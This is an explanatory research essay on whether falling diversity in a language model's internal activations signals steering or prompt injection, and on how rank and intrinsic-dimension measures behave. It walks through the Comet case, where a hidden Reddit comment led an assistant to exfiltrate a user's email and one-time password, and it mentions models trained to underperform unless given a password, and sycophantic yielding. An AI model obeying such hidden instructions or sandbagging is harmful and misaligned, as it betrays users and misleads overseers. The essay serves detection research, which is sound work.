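# Reduced representational diversity as a sign that a language model is being steered

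## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Before producing each word, it computes long lists of numbers for every piece of the text, which researchers with access to the model can record and study. Much of this work is meant to improve safety by detecting from these numbers whether a model is following its user's request or instructions that someone else inserted. One proposal is to look at the variety of internal patterns the model uses. On this view, it should use many of the patterns available to it when it answers freely and few when it is being manipulated.

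In August 2025 Brave, which makes a web browser, disclosed a weakness in Comet, a competing browser with a built-in AI assistant. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib demonstrated it on a Reddit page in *Agentic Browser Security*. When the user clicked a button to summarise the page, the assistant followed instructions in a comment hidden behind a spoiler tag. It looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login password, read the password in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the password in reply to the comment, where the attacker could collect them. Comet had passed the page to its model without marking which words came from the user and which from the page. Such attacks need little skill. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, planted six instructions in a fake council page about bin collections, and four reached the model as ordinary page text. Mascellino (2026),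 in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

Suppose someone recorded the assistant's internal numbers on that Reddit page, once with the hidden comment and once without it. The claim is that the numbers would spread over fewer directions in the run where the assistant obeyed the comment, and that this narrowing would mark the loss of whatever deliberation the assistant would otherwise have done. This is plausible because a fair summary has to take account of the post, the replies, the disagreements among them and what the user probably wants to know, while an order to fetch a password makes nearly all of that irrelevant. The opposite is also plausible, because the hijacked assistant has two tasks in its input instead of one, and the second task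 might well add directions.

### What happens inside the model

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Mistral 7B, a small open model common in this literature, has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries.

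A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and the running total for each token is the residual stream. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, give the update, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_h a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $r_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, each $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of one attention head, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of a small network (the MLP) that works on each token separately. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token to another. For token $i$, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and then adds to $i$ a mixture of what those tokens hold, in proportion to the weights. This is how a comment halfway down a web page can alter the words that an assistant produces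 at the end.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. The entropy of these probabilities is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of a vector, and representational diversity is the number of directions over which a set of activations spreads. A single activation is a point, so it has no spread. The set could be the activations of all tokens in one prompt at one layer (the token cloud), which shows how varied the model's processing of that prompt is, or the last-token activations of many prompts, which show how differently the model treats them. For someone who suspects that one assistant has been hijacked, the token cloud is the most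 natural set to examine. However, *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose work on injected instructions comes closest to the claim, measured last-token activations across thousands of prompts.

### What counts as steering

Steering is any influence that moves a model toward a chosen output by means other than the merits of the case. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, writers often characterise manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, though philosophers dispute this. The same dispute applies to the definition of steering. For example, a speaker who gives only true reasons but withholds the awkward ones is arguably manipulating his listeners, even though he influences them entirely through reasons.

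Four kinds of influence fall under the definition, and the evidence for each differs enough that they need separate names.

The most literal form of steering is the steering vector, which Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes as a learned bias that an experimenter adds to the activations while the model runs. Braun finds its effects unreliable for many behaviours. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical method. The experimenters averaged the activations at the start of the answer over prompts that showed the unwanted behaviour, subtracted the average over the other prompts, and scaled the difference to unit length to get a vector $v$. They then added $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at layer 40, at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. The prompt stays the same, so the vector changes the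 output without giving the model a reason to change it.

An injected instruction works through the text instead. The Comet attack is an example of goal hijacking, in which somebody replaces the user's task with another. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) formalises the case where a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) sets a goal $G$ and a crafted input makes the model pursue a different goal $G'$. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes prompt injection, which disguises input text as instructions from the system, from the related jailbreak prompt, which disguises a harmful request as a harmless one. On either route, an attempt counts as steering only if it succeeds, so a model that reads the hidden comment and still summarises the page has not been steered.

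Persuasion pushes a model toward an answer without changing the task. Sun and colleagues placed a logical, credibility-based or emotional appeal for a wrong option before the answer choices and checked whether models switched. Such experiments are hard to classify because a logical appeal at least resembles a reason. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) avoids this problem with pressure statements that assert an answer without any reasoning, facts or numbers. These statements read equally naturally whether the answer is right or wrong, so they can hardly be evidence either way. Even so, in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models adopted a pushed answer 15.0% of the time when the user merely repeated it, and slightly less often when the user supported it with fallacies or emotional appeals.

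Training differs from all of these because it changes the model itself, so its influence is present on every later prompt. Fay and colleagues, for instance, trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Here too, it matters whether the output changed. *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* describes versions of the open model Qwen-3 trained toward flattery or toward length, but their flattery scores were the same as the comparison model's, at about 0.41. The experimenters tried to steer these models, but it is doubtful that they succeeded.

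Most influence on a model is proper. Users give instructions and supply facts, and a model that ignored both would be useless. Some cases are harder to classify. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for complete worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document, and both solved the sixth problem correctly. The hidden problem seems to be an improper influence because the document enlarged the assignment without the authority to do so, although no harm resulted and the user had arguably asked for the whole quiz. If the user had typed the same problem into the chat, solving it would simply have been following instructions. The difference is who has authority over the task,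 which is a fact about people outside the model and need not affect its activations.

Steering is hard to distinguish from a response to evidence when a doctor disagrees with a model's diagnosis. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model made a diagnosis and a clinician then repeated the same objection for ten turns, in some runs with the statement "I am the attending/chief physician in this specialty". The experimenters counted changes that corrected an error separately from changes that spoiled a right answer. Not every change should count as steering, because a chief physician's disagreement is some evidence, as it would be for a junior doctor. A model that reconsiders when it first meets the objection is therefore responding to the merits, if only in a thin sense. The tenth repetition adds no new evidence, so a model that gives way only then has yielded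 to pressure, even if the new diagnosis is right.

### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation is processing that keeps several answers open and selects between them based on the evidence. A model that keeps four options open and then picks one at random has not deliberated, and neither has a model that retrieves the only answer it ever considered. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) describes a related distinction in standard models of human choice, between the evolving state of the evidence and the rule for when to stop collecting it.

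*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the process in models that reason in repeated internal steps without writing anything down. Decoding the answer at each step showed that the probability was spread roughly evenly over the options at first. Then one option began to lead, typically the wrong one closest in meaning to the question, and in some runs the model later abandoned it for another. When none of the options was correct, the entropy over them stayed high.

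The length of a model's written reasoning should not be used as a stand-in for representational diversity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, while the model went on producing text that looked like working-out. On hard science questions, the answer became predictable only gradually as the text advanced. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce cognitive bias in the range it tested. An irrelevant number placed in the question continued to influence the answer however many tokens the model used.

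Steered models can also be long-winded, so manipulation does not always look abrupt. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, pushed a model's activations along the direction that encodes its decision whether to use a tool. This lengthened the reasoning, and when it flipped the decision, the written reasoning often contained rationalizations for the new choice. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), agreement with a user's wrong answer was barely predictable from the prompt and built up during the reasoning.

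Accuracy is no better as a proxy for deliberation, since careful deliberation can lead to a wrong answer and a reflexive answer can be right. People most often confuse deliberation with uncertainty, perhaps because entropy makes uncertainty easy to measure. Three cases help distinguish the two.

An unsteered language model asked for seven plus five answers immediately and correctly, with very low entropy and no deliberation. Any detector that treats missing deliberation as a sign of steering will therefore raise a false alarm on every easy sum.

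Given a hard diagnosis with conflicting findings, the model might weigh them and settle on the right answer with great confidence. Its entropy at the end would be as low as it was for the sum, so measuring only the final answer would miss the earlier deliberation.

If the model is then given a string of random words, the entropy of the next token is high because almost anything could follow, but there are no candidate answers or evidence to deliberate about. This case also gives a first reason for caution about diversity. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's token cloud (roughly, the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally) rises when the text's meaning is disrupted. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), which looks at the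 representations of many inputs together, finds that the peak in intrinsic dimension at the middle layers shrinks on random text. Gibberish is therefore unusually diverse by one measure and unusually uniform by the other, and neither result has anything to do with weighing answers.

### Four premises

With the terms in place, the claim comes apart into four premises:

1. Steering narrows the computation, in that fewer considerations take part in producing the output.
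2. Such narrowing lowers the measured diversity of the activations.
3. Ordinary operation, with nobody steering, does not produce the same fall.
4. The relation holds across models, layers and kinds of steering.

None of these is obviously true or false, and each matters for a different reason. If steering does not narrow the representations in a way the statistics can measure, we will observe no fall in diversity. If ordinary operation produces the same fall, the fall is real but cannot be used as a sign of steering. If the relation holds in only one model or one layer, it is only a fact about that model.

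Sun and colleagues provide some support for the claim that steering narrows the computation. They trace successful persuasion to a handful of attention heads that copy an option without reasoning over evidence. But the same heads do the same copying when the model answers correctly. Persuasion changes which option they copy, and it is not clear that this change makes the computation narrower. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, finds that a rank-based measure rises when an instruction makes a model lie about something it knows, and explains the rise as conflict between the lie and the knowledge. If a hijacked model likewise goes on representing the task it has dropped, its diversity could rise instead of falling.

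Narrowing may not show up as a lower measurement, partly because different statistics can move in opposite directions. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), local intrinsic dimension fell with depth in five of seven models while a global measure of rank rose. The change may also be too small to detect. Sun and colleagues found that the decisive heads encode four answer options as the corners of a tetrahedron, which needs only three dimensions. If a model stopped weighing four options and fixed on one, that code would lose at most three directions out of thousands. A statistic computed over the whole activation could easily miss this, and a large fall in such a statistic would have to come mostly from something else.

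Early evidence from ordinary operation weighs against the claim. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that normal reasoning collapses onto few dimensions in every model it examined, and that the collapse by itself does not separate sound reasoning from degenerate reasoning. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) finds that ordinary prompting consistently reshapes the geometry of activations toward the instructed task, which is close to what the claim predicts for a hijacking. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found that the rank of the change a system prompt makes to activations did not predict how deep into the network the prompt's effect reached, after controlling for the size of the change. Li, Agrawal and colleagues also observed rank collapsing, expanding and then compressing again during normal training.

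The literature has the least evidence on whether the claim holds generally, and no study appears to have tested the whole claim. Such a study would have to steer models in several ways, confirm that the outputs moved, measure diversity against matched prompts that do not steer the model, and establish separately whether deliberation took place. Existing studies do parts of this. Fay and colleagues cover six models and two kinds of attack, injected instructions and training, but they test neither persuasion nor deliberation. They describe the activations under attack as compressed, but also find them more widely dispersed. *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* finds a sharp fall in dimension at a single layer, in the comparison model as well as in the models trained to flatter or to write long answers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separates jailbreak prompts from harmless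 ones by how next-token entropy, measured at intermediate layers, changes along the prompt. It does not check whether the jailbreaks worked, so it detects attempts that the model may well have refused.

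## How the diversity of activations is measured

Several common measures summarize the diversity of a set of activations as a single number. These measures can give conflicting results, so it matters what each one captures and how researchers processed the activations before computing it.

### Counting directions by variance

The activations form the rows of a matrix $Z$, with $N$ rows (one for each activation) and $d$ columns (one for each entry of the vectors). Each row is a point in $d$-dimensional space. After the points are centered at the origin, the first direction is the one along which they vary most, and each later direction is the one along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the covariance matrix of the activations.

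Suppose the activations have variances of 4, 2 and 1 along three perpendicular directions, and zero in every other direction. They form a stretched and flattened ball, and the ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, is 3. The rank would also be 3 if the variances were 4, 0.0001 and 0.0001, even though the activations would then lie almost on a line. Rounding error alone can make a tiny eigenvalue nonzero, so the rank is nearly useless for real activations.

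Effective rank is a softer count. It treats each direction's share of the total variance as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

In the example, the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the entropy is 0.956, and the effective rank is about 2.60. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into a count of directions. The effective rank is exactly $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally, so it is 1 when one direction has all the variance.

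The participation ratio, which is popular in neuroscience, does a similar job without logarithms:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio here is 49/21, or about 2.33. It is lower than the effective rank because squaring gives the large eigenvalues more weight. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues that barely changes when a tiny one is added. They add that if the participation ratio is 10, the ten largest directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

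RankMe uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the activation matrix where effective rank uses the eigenvalues of the covariance. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, define it as

$$\text{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. If the matrix is centred, its singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so RankMe works with standard deviations where effective rank works with variances. The square roots of 4, 2 and 1 are 2, 1.41 and 1, which are closer together than the variances, and centred RankMe comes out at about 2.89. Garrido and colleagues designed the statistic for image models that learn without labels, to help choose between training runs. They warn that it should only compare runs of the same method,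 since rank is not the only thing that affects performance. Comparing a steered language model with an unsteered one is some distance from that purpose.

In 2007, Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* defined effective rank for any matrix, using its singular values. Applying the formula to the activations themselves gives RankMe. Applying it to their covariance matrix, whose singular values are the same as its eigenvalues, gives what most recent work on language models calls effective rank. Both uses follow the original definition, so two papers could report effective ranks of 2.89 and 2.60 for the same set of activations. Roy and Vetterli also proved that effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that rotating or uniformly rescaling the data leaves it unchanged.

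Matrix entropy belongs to the same family. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compute it from the eigenvalues of $K = ZZ^\top$, a table of the similarities between every pair of activations:

$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln \sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i(K)}{\operatorname{tr}(K)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(K)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the fraction is again a share. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the case they mostly use, the formula becomes the ordinary entropy of the shares. If the matrix is centred, the exponential of this entropy is the effective rank, so the matrix entropy in the example is 0.956. With $\alpha = 2$, the exponential of the formula is the participation ratio. But their formula does not subtract the mean, which can change the result a good deal on real activations.

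Skean and colleagues also state as a theorem that effective rank, in Roy and Vetterli's sense, never exceeds the exponential of the matrix entropy. The example refutes this, because its effective rank is 2.89 and the exponential of its matrix entropy is 2.60. Their proof rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set adds up to one, but still treats the eigenvalues as the squares of the singular values, which is no longer true after the rescaling. The effective rank is actually never smaller than the exponential of the matrix entropy, because squaring a set of shares and rescaling them can only make them more uneven. Their measurements do not depend on the theorem.

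These statistics can move in opposite directions, even though all of them put the example between 2.3 and 2.9. Suppose a cloud of activations has half its variance in one direction and the other half spread evenly over fifty more. Its effective rank is 14.1 and its participation ratio is 3.9. If some influence rearranges the activations so that eight directions share the variance equally, both statistics become 8, so effective rank falls by almost half while the participation ratio doubles. Whether the influence "narrowed" the activations depends on how much weight one gives to the long tail of weak directions, which the claim about steering leaves unspecified.

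### Counting dimensions by neighbours

All of these statistics measure how the whole cloud spreads along straight lines. Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud near any one of its points. If the points fill the stretched ball from the example, describing them takes three coordinates everywhere, so the intrinsic dimension is 3 however unequal the variances are. If the points lie along a thin thread that winds through the ball, their variances could still be 4, 2 and 1, which would leave every statistic above unchanged. But the distance along the thread would be enough to locate each point, so the intrinsic dimension would be 1.

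To estimate it, one can use the distances between neighbours. The two-nearest-neighbours method, or TwoNN, takes for each point the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the next nearest, and forms the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Assume that the points are spread evenly over this small neighbourhood. Then the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds some number $x$ exactly when the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/x$ of the centre, and a ball of that smaller radius has a fraction $x^{-d}$ of the volume, where $d$ is now the intrinsic dimension. Hence

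$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

Large ratios are rare when $d$ is large. Half of all ratios exceed 2 in one dimension, 1.26 in three dimensions and about 1.07 in ten. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so the two neighbours are at almost the same distance.

From here there are several ways to read off $d$. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) plots $-\ln(1 - P(\mu))$ against $\ln \mu$, with $P(\mu)$ the share of observed ratios up to $\mu$, and takes the slope of the best straight line through the origin. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) gives a closed form,

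$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}$$

for $n$ points. For the filled ball the logarithms would average one third, which gives 3.

The original proposal, *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), uses only two neighbours because the density of points is more likely to be constant over a tiny region than over a large one. This makes the estimate sensitive to noise. If the thread is slightly fuzzy, it looks like a solid cylinder at distances smaller than the fuzz and has dimension 3. At somewhat larger distances it has dimension 1. At still larger distances, neighbouring windings come into range and the estimate is wrong again.

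The generalised ratios estimator, GRIDE, makes the scale adjustable. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, introduced it as more robust to noise than TwoNN. In its usual form it compares the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour with the distance to the $k$-th. If the density is constant out to the $2k$-th neighbour, the ratio $\mu$ has the density

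$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)}\;\mu^{-kd-1}\,\big(1 - \mu^{-d}\big)^{k-1}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant. The estimate is the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable, and $k = 1$ brings back TwoNN. Researchers then repeat the estimate for several values of $k$ and look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the answer hardly changes. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* picks the plateau by eye for every combination of model, text collection and layer. That leaves some room for judgement, although the paper reports that its estimates are robust to changes in scale. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) GRIDE's results are described as highly correlated with those of TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood method.

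TwoNN and GRIDE give one dimension for a whole set, while local intrinsic dimension gives one for each point. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that another point lies within distance $r$ of the point in question. Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, use the standard definition

$$\text{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0^+} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

If $F(r)$ grows as $r^d$, as it does inside a solid region of dimension $d$, the fraction is $d$. In practice, one estimates $d$ from the $k$ nearest neighbours. Their average distance $\bar r$ should be about $d/(d+1)$ times the distance $w$ to the farthest of them, so $\bar r/(w - \bar r)$ estimates $d$. Inside the filled ball, the average is three quarters of the largest distance, so the estimate is 3. Yung and colleagues print the formula with an additional factor of $k$, which, by their own definitions of the terms, makes every value $k$ times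 as large. This doesn't affect comparisons between prompts at a fixed $k$, but the values are not dimensions in the ordinary sense.

Local intrinsic dimension is attractive for detection because, unlike the other statistics, it can be computed for one suspicious prompt at one token. The calculation uses the activation's neighbours in a reference collection recorded earlier, so the value depends heavily on what is in that collection, as Yung and colleagues acknowledge. They found that estimates for individual tokens were of little use for catching adversarial prompts, because a token's neighbours were often stop words such as "the" and "of". Their measurements for whole prompts come from a small separate network that they trained to tell collections of harmless prompts apart. These measurements describe the geometry of the text as that network encodes it, not the activations of the language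 model under attack.

### Which activations go into the set

Diversity could fall across prompts without falling within any of them. Suppose fifty web pages contain the same hidden instruction, and an assistant follows it on every page. The last-token activations of the fifty prompts may cluster together, since the assistant is about to do the same thing each time. But the activations of the tokens within each page still reflect the rest of the page as well as the instruction, so they could be as spread out as before, or more so.

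Repeated samples of one prompt could be used to test whether the assistant might have done something else. This is perhaps the set closest to the idea of deliberation, because it can show whether several answers were still open. Apart from rounding, a model computes the same activations for the same prompt every time, and runs diverge only after random sampling has picked different tokens. The set must therefore come from the generated text, and its spread depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A low temperature would reduce the measured diversity of any model, whether or not it was being steered.

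Skean and colleagues compute a "prompt entropy" from the tokens of one prompt and a "dataset entropy" from many prompts, each represented by the average of its tokens instead of the last one. Other researchers pool all the tokens of many texts into one set, which mixes the variety within texts with the variety between them.

Experiments with scrambled text show most clearly that the set matters. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* took 2,244 texts, cut each to 1,024 tokens and shuffled the tokens to varying degrees, from swapping a few large blocks to a complete scramble. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the intrinsic dimension of the token cloud peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak was higher when the shuffling was more thorough. Two other estimators gave the same result. Replacing 10% of the words with random ones,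 while keeping the rest in order, was also enough to raise the dimension measurably, and the increase levelled off when around 40–60% were replaced.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* found the opposite for last tokens. The study ran batches of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, from three collections of text through five models of similar size, including Llama 3 8B. The intrinsic dimension of the last-token activations had a marked peak on normal text but stayed low at every layer on shuffled text.

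The two sets also differ in scale. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* puts the dimension of a token cloud at the order of 10 and that of last tokens across prompts at the order of 40. These figures are loose, and the last-token study describes its own values as of order 10. The difference in the sign of shuffling's effect is better supported. The token-cloud paper reran a simplified version of the last-token analysis on Llama with its own collection of texts, and shuffling again lowered the last-token peak, so the disagreement does not come from the model or the collection. The text lengths still differed, with 20 tokens in the last-token analysis and 1,024 in the token-cloud analysis, but the last-token study had found very similar results at 128 tokens in the two models it checked.

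Scrambling a text pushes the two numbers apart because it breaks the connections between tokens. The tokens in a coherent text are about the same things, so their activations share much of their content and the cloud occupies fewer dimensions than it would if they were unrelated. Shuffling the text expands the cloud. Token-cloud dimension also tends to be higher for texts that the model predicts poorly, and scrambled text is very hard to predict.

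The activation at a prompt's last token summarizes the text before it. Coherent passages differ in subject, tone, grammar and what is likely to come next, so their summaries can differ in many independent ways. Scrambled passages leave mostly the choice of words to summarize, so their activations vary in fewer ways. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* instead attributes the lower dimension to shuffled last tokens sharing less meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of token clouds, in which sharing less meaning raises the dimension. The explanation from lost structure seems better supported, because the last-token study found no such peak in untrained models and found that it grew during training.

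An injected instruction also disrupts a text, though less than shuffling does. There is thus no reason to expect its effects on a token cloud and on last tokens to have the same sign, and a study of one effect is poor evidence about the other.

### Centring, normalisation, layer and sample size

The mean activation of a language model is often large, so subtracting it can change the measured diversity considerably. If the cloud in the running example is centred 10 units from the origin, along its longest direction, then without centring the variance of 4 in that direction becomes $4 + 10^2 = 104$. Effective rank drops from 2.60 to 1.16 and RankMe from 2.89 to 1.86, although the cloud's shape has not changed. Skipping this step can also raise the effective rank. If the centre lies only $\sqrt{2}$ units away, in a direction that the cloud does not otherwise use, the eigenvalues become 4, 2,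 2 and 1 and the effective rank is 3.57.

The original RankMe does not centre the activations, while effective rank does, because it is computed from their covariance. Centring can also mean two things. Chun and colleagues distinguish the usual practice of subtracting each entry's average over all activations from subtracting each activation's average over its own entries. The two generally give different dimensions. Neighbour-based estimates avoid the problem because shifting all the activations by the same vector does not change the distances between them.

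A few enormous values can distort these statistics more than failing to subtract the mean. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, examined Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and activations of 1,024 entries, as its developers released it. Wang collected an activation for every token of 256 texts, about 31,000 in all. Each statistic was computed on the raw activations and again after per-token normalisation, which rescales every activation to the same length and keeps only its direction.

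| Layer | Activations | Effective rank | RankMe | Centred RankMe | Share of variance in the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | raw | 1.06 | 120.13 | 121.24 | 99.5% |
| 14 | normalised | 308.96 | 718.24 | 782.25 | 5.8% |
| last | raw | 192.90 | 770.63 | 822.50 | 13.4% |
| last | normalised | 192.19 | 765.11 | 818.28 | 13.1% |

In an unsteered model, the raw activations at layer 14 have an effective rank of only 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, because massive activations put 99.5% of the variance into one direction. Effective rank alone could therefore make a normal model look as if its representations had collapsed. RankMe on the same activations is about 120.

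The gap between 1.06 and 120 comes from the square root. If the running example gains a fourth direction that holds 99.5% of the total variance, the eigenvalues become 1,393, 4, 2 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.04. The square roots of the eigenvalues are 37.3, 2, 1.41 and 1. The three small directions make up about a tenth of the sum of these square roots, so centred RankMe is higher, at 1.57. With a thousand small directions instead of three, the difference is much larger.

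Effective rank is a poor measure of diversity when one direction holds almost all the variance. If that direction holds exactly 99.5%, the effective rank must lie between 1.03 and 1.07, however the other 1,023 directions share the remainder. The model could lose nearly all of its variety outside that direction and the effective rank would change by only a few hundredths. Wang therefore concludes that no threshold on effective rank could serve as a detector in this case. The participation ratio varies even less, staying at about 1.01. TwoNN should be affected much less if the extreme values fall on only a few tokens, because each token contributes one ratio and a few unusual ratios hardly change an average over thousands.

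Normalisation raises effective rank at layer 14 from 1.06 to 309, because a token with enormous entries no longer counts for more than any other. It changes almost nothing at the last layer, because Wang took those activations after the model's own final normalisation step, which had already made their lengths similar. Normalising also discards length, so an influence that worked by making activations longer or shorter would not be detected. Wang shows that after this normalisation, the total variance of the tokens determines their average similarity, so a study that reports a change in both is reporting the same finding twice.

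In the table, effective rank rises from 1 to 193 between layer 14 and the last layer on raw activations, but falls from 309 to 192 on normalised ones. RankMe rises in both cases. Whether this model's activations expand or contract over the second half of its layers therefore depends on both the statistic and how the activations are prepared. Wang also found that during some kinds of damaging training, centring alone could change whether RankMe rose or fell.

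Diversity varies so much with depth that comparing different layers is close to meaningless. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the matrix entropy of Llama-3.1-8B starts high, drops sharply after the first layer and climbs again to a peak around layer 27. Qwen3-4B follows a similar course, with its peak at layer 28. The dimension of last-token activations has a quite different profile. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* places the main peak roughly between layers 6 and 20 in four of its models and between layers 17 and 23 in the other, OPT. A study that searches all 32 layers of a model for the largest fall in diversity will nearly always find a fall, so it needs to fix the layer in advance or correct for the search.

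The number of activations matters too, in a way that bears directly on prompts with hidden text. A centred set of $N$ activations cannot spread over more than $N-1$ directions, so two activations always have an effective rank of 1. Chun and colleagues derive how the bias fades as the set grows. For $P$ activations with $Q$ recorded entries and a true participation ratio $\gamma$, the value one measures follows

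$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

on average, provided that all three quantities are large and the activations have similar lengths. Suppose the true value is 100 and the vectors have 4,096 entries. One would then measure about 49 from 100 activations and about 89 from 1,000. The formula assumes that the activations are independent draws, which neighbouring tokens of a text are not, so for token clouds it is a rough guide at best. Still, it shows that a page could gain a good deal of apparent diversity merely by getting longer.

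Skean and colleagues also found that longer prompts had higher matrix entropy in Pythia 410M, another small open model, although the entropy grew more slowly once they normalised it for length. Repeating tokens sharply lowered the entropy of the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the first few layers. An attacker who pastes the same instruction twenty times might therefore lower the diversity of the token cloud just by repeating it, whether or not the model obeys.

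Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms that pair an activation or an entry with itself, and remove most of it by averaging only over terms that pair distinct activations and entries. Their corrected estimate did not depend on sample size in tests on data that included language model activations. For RankMe, Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 samples, far more than the number of tokens in an ordinary prompt. Neighbour-based estimates are less biased by sample size but still need enough points to find close neighbours. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* recommends at least about 500 tokens, and many user requests are a tenth of that length.

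### What a report of lower diversity has to specify

A claim that diversity fell when a model was steered can be tested only if it specifies the prompts, the measure, the layer, the normalisation, the size of the drop and the runs being compared. For example, a study might use 400 pairs of prompts (the numbers here are invented), with each prompt 1,000 tokens long and the two in a pair identical except for one paragraph. It might then report that the effective rank of the token cloud at layer 14, after per-token normalisation, was on average 12 lower in runs where the model followed the inserted paragraph than in runs where the paragraph was harmless.

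This description gives the statistic, with enough of its definition to distinguish effective rank from RankMe, along with the set of vectors, the layer, how the vectors were prepared, and the size and sign of the change. For RankMe or matrix entropy, it would also need to include whether the vectors were centred and, if so, whether each condition was centred on its own mean or both on a shared one. For an intrinsic dimension, it would need the estimator and the number of neighbours. A local intrinsic dimension would also require the reference collection.

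The choice of which prompts to compare matters as much as the formula for diversity. A prompt with an injected order is usually longer than the same prompt without it, and may be more repetitive or harder to predict. Any of these differences can change the measured diversity, whether or not the model obeys the order. The control prompt should therefore include an inserted paragraph of the same length and style that contains no instruction. The reported result should also include the spread of the differences across pairs, because an average fall of 12 means little if two harmless paragraphs commonly differ by 30.

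## Why activations collapse when nobody is steering the model

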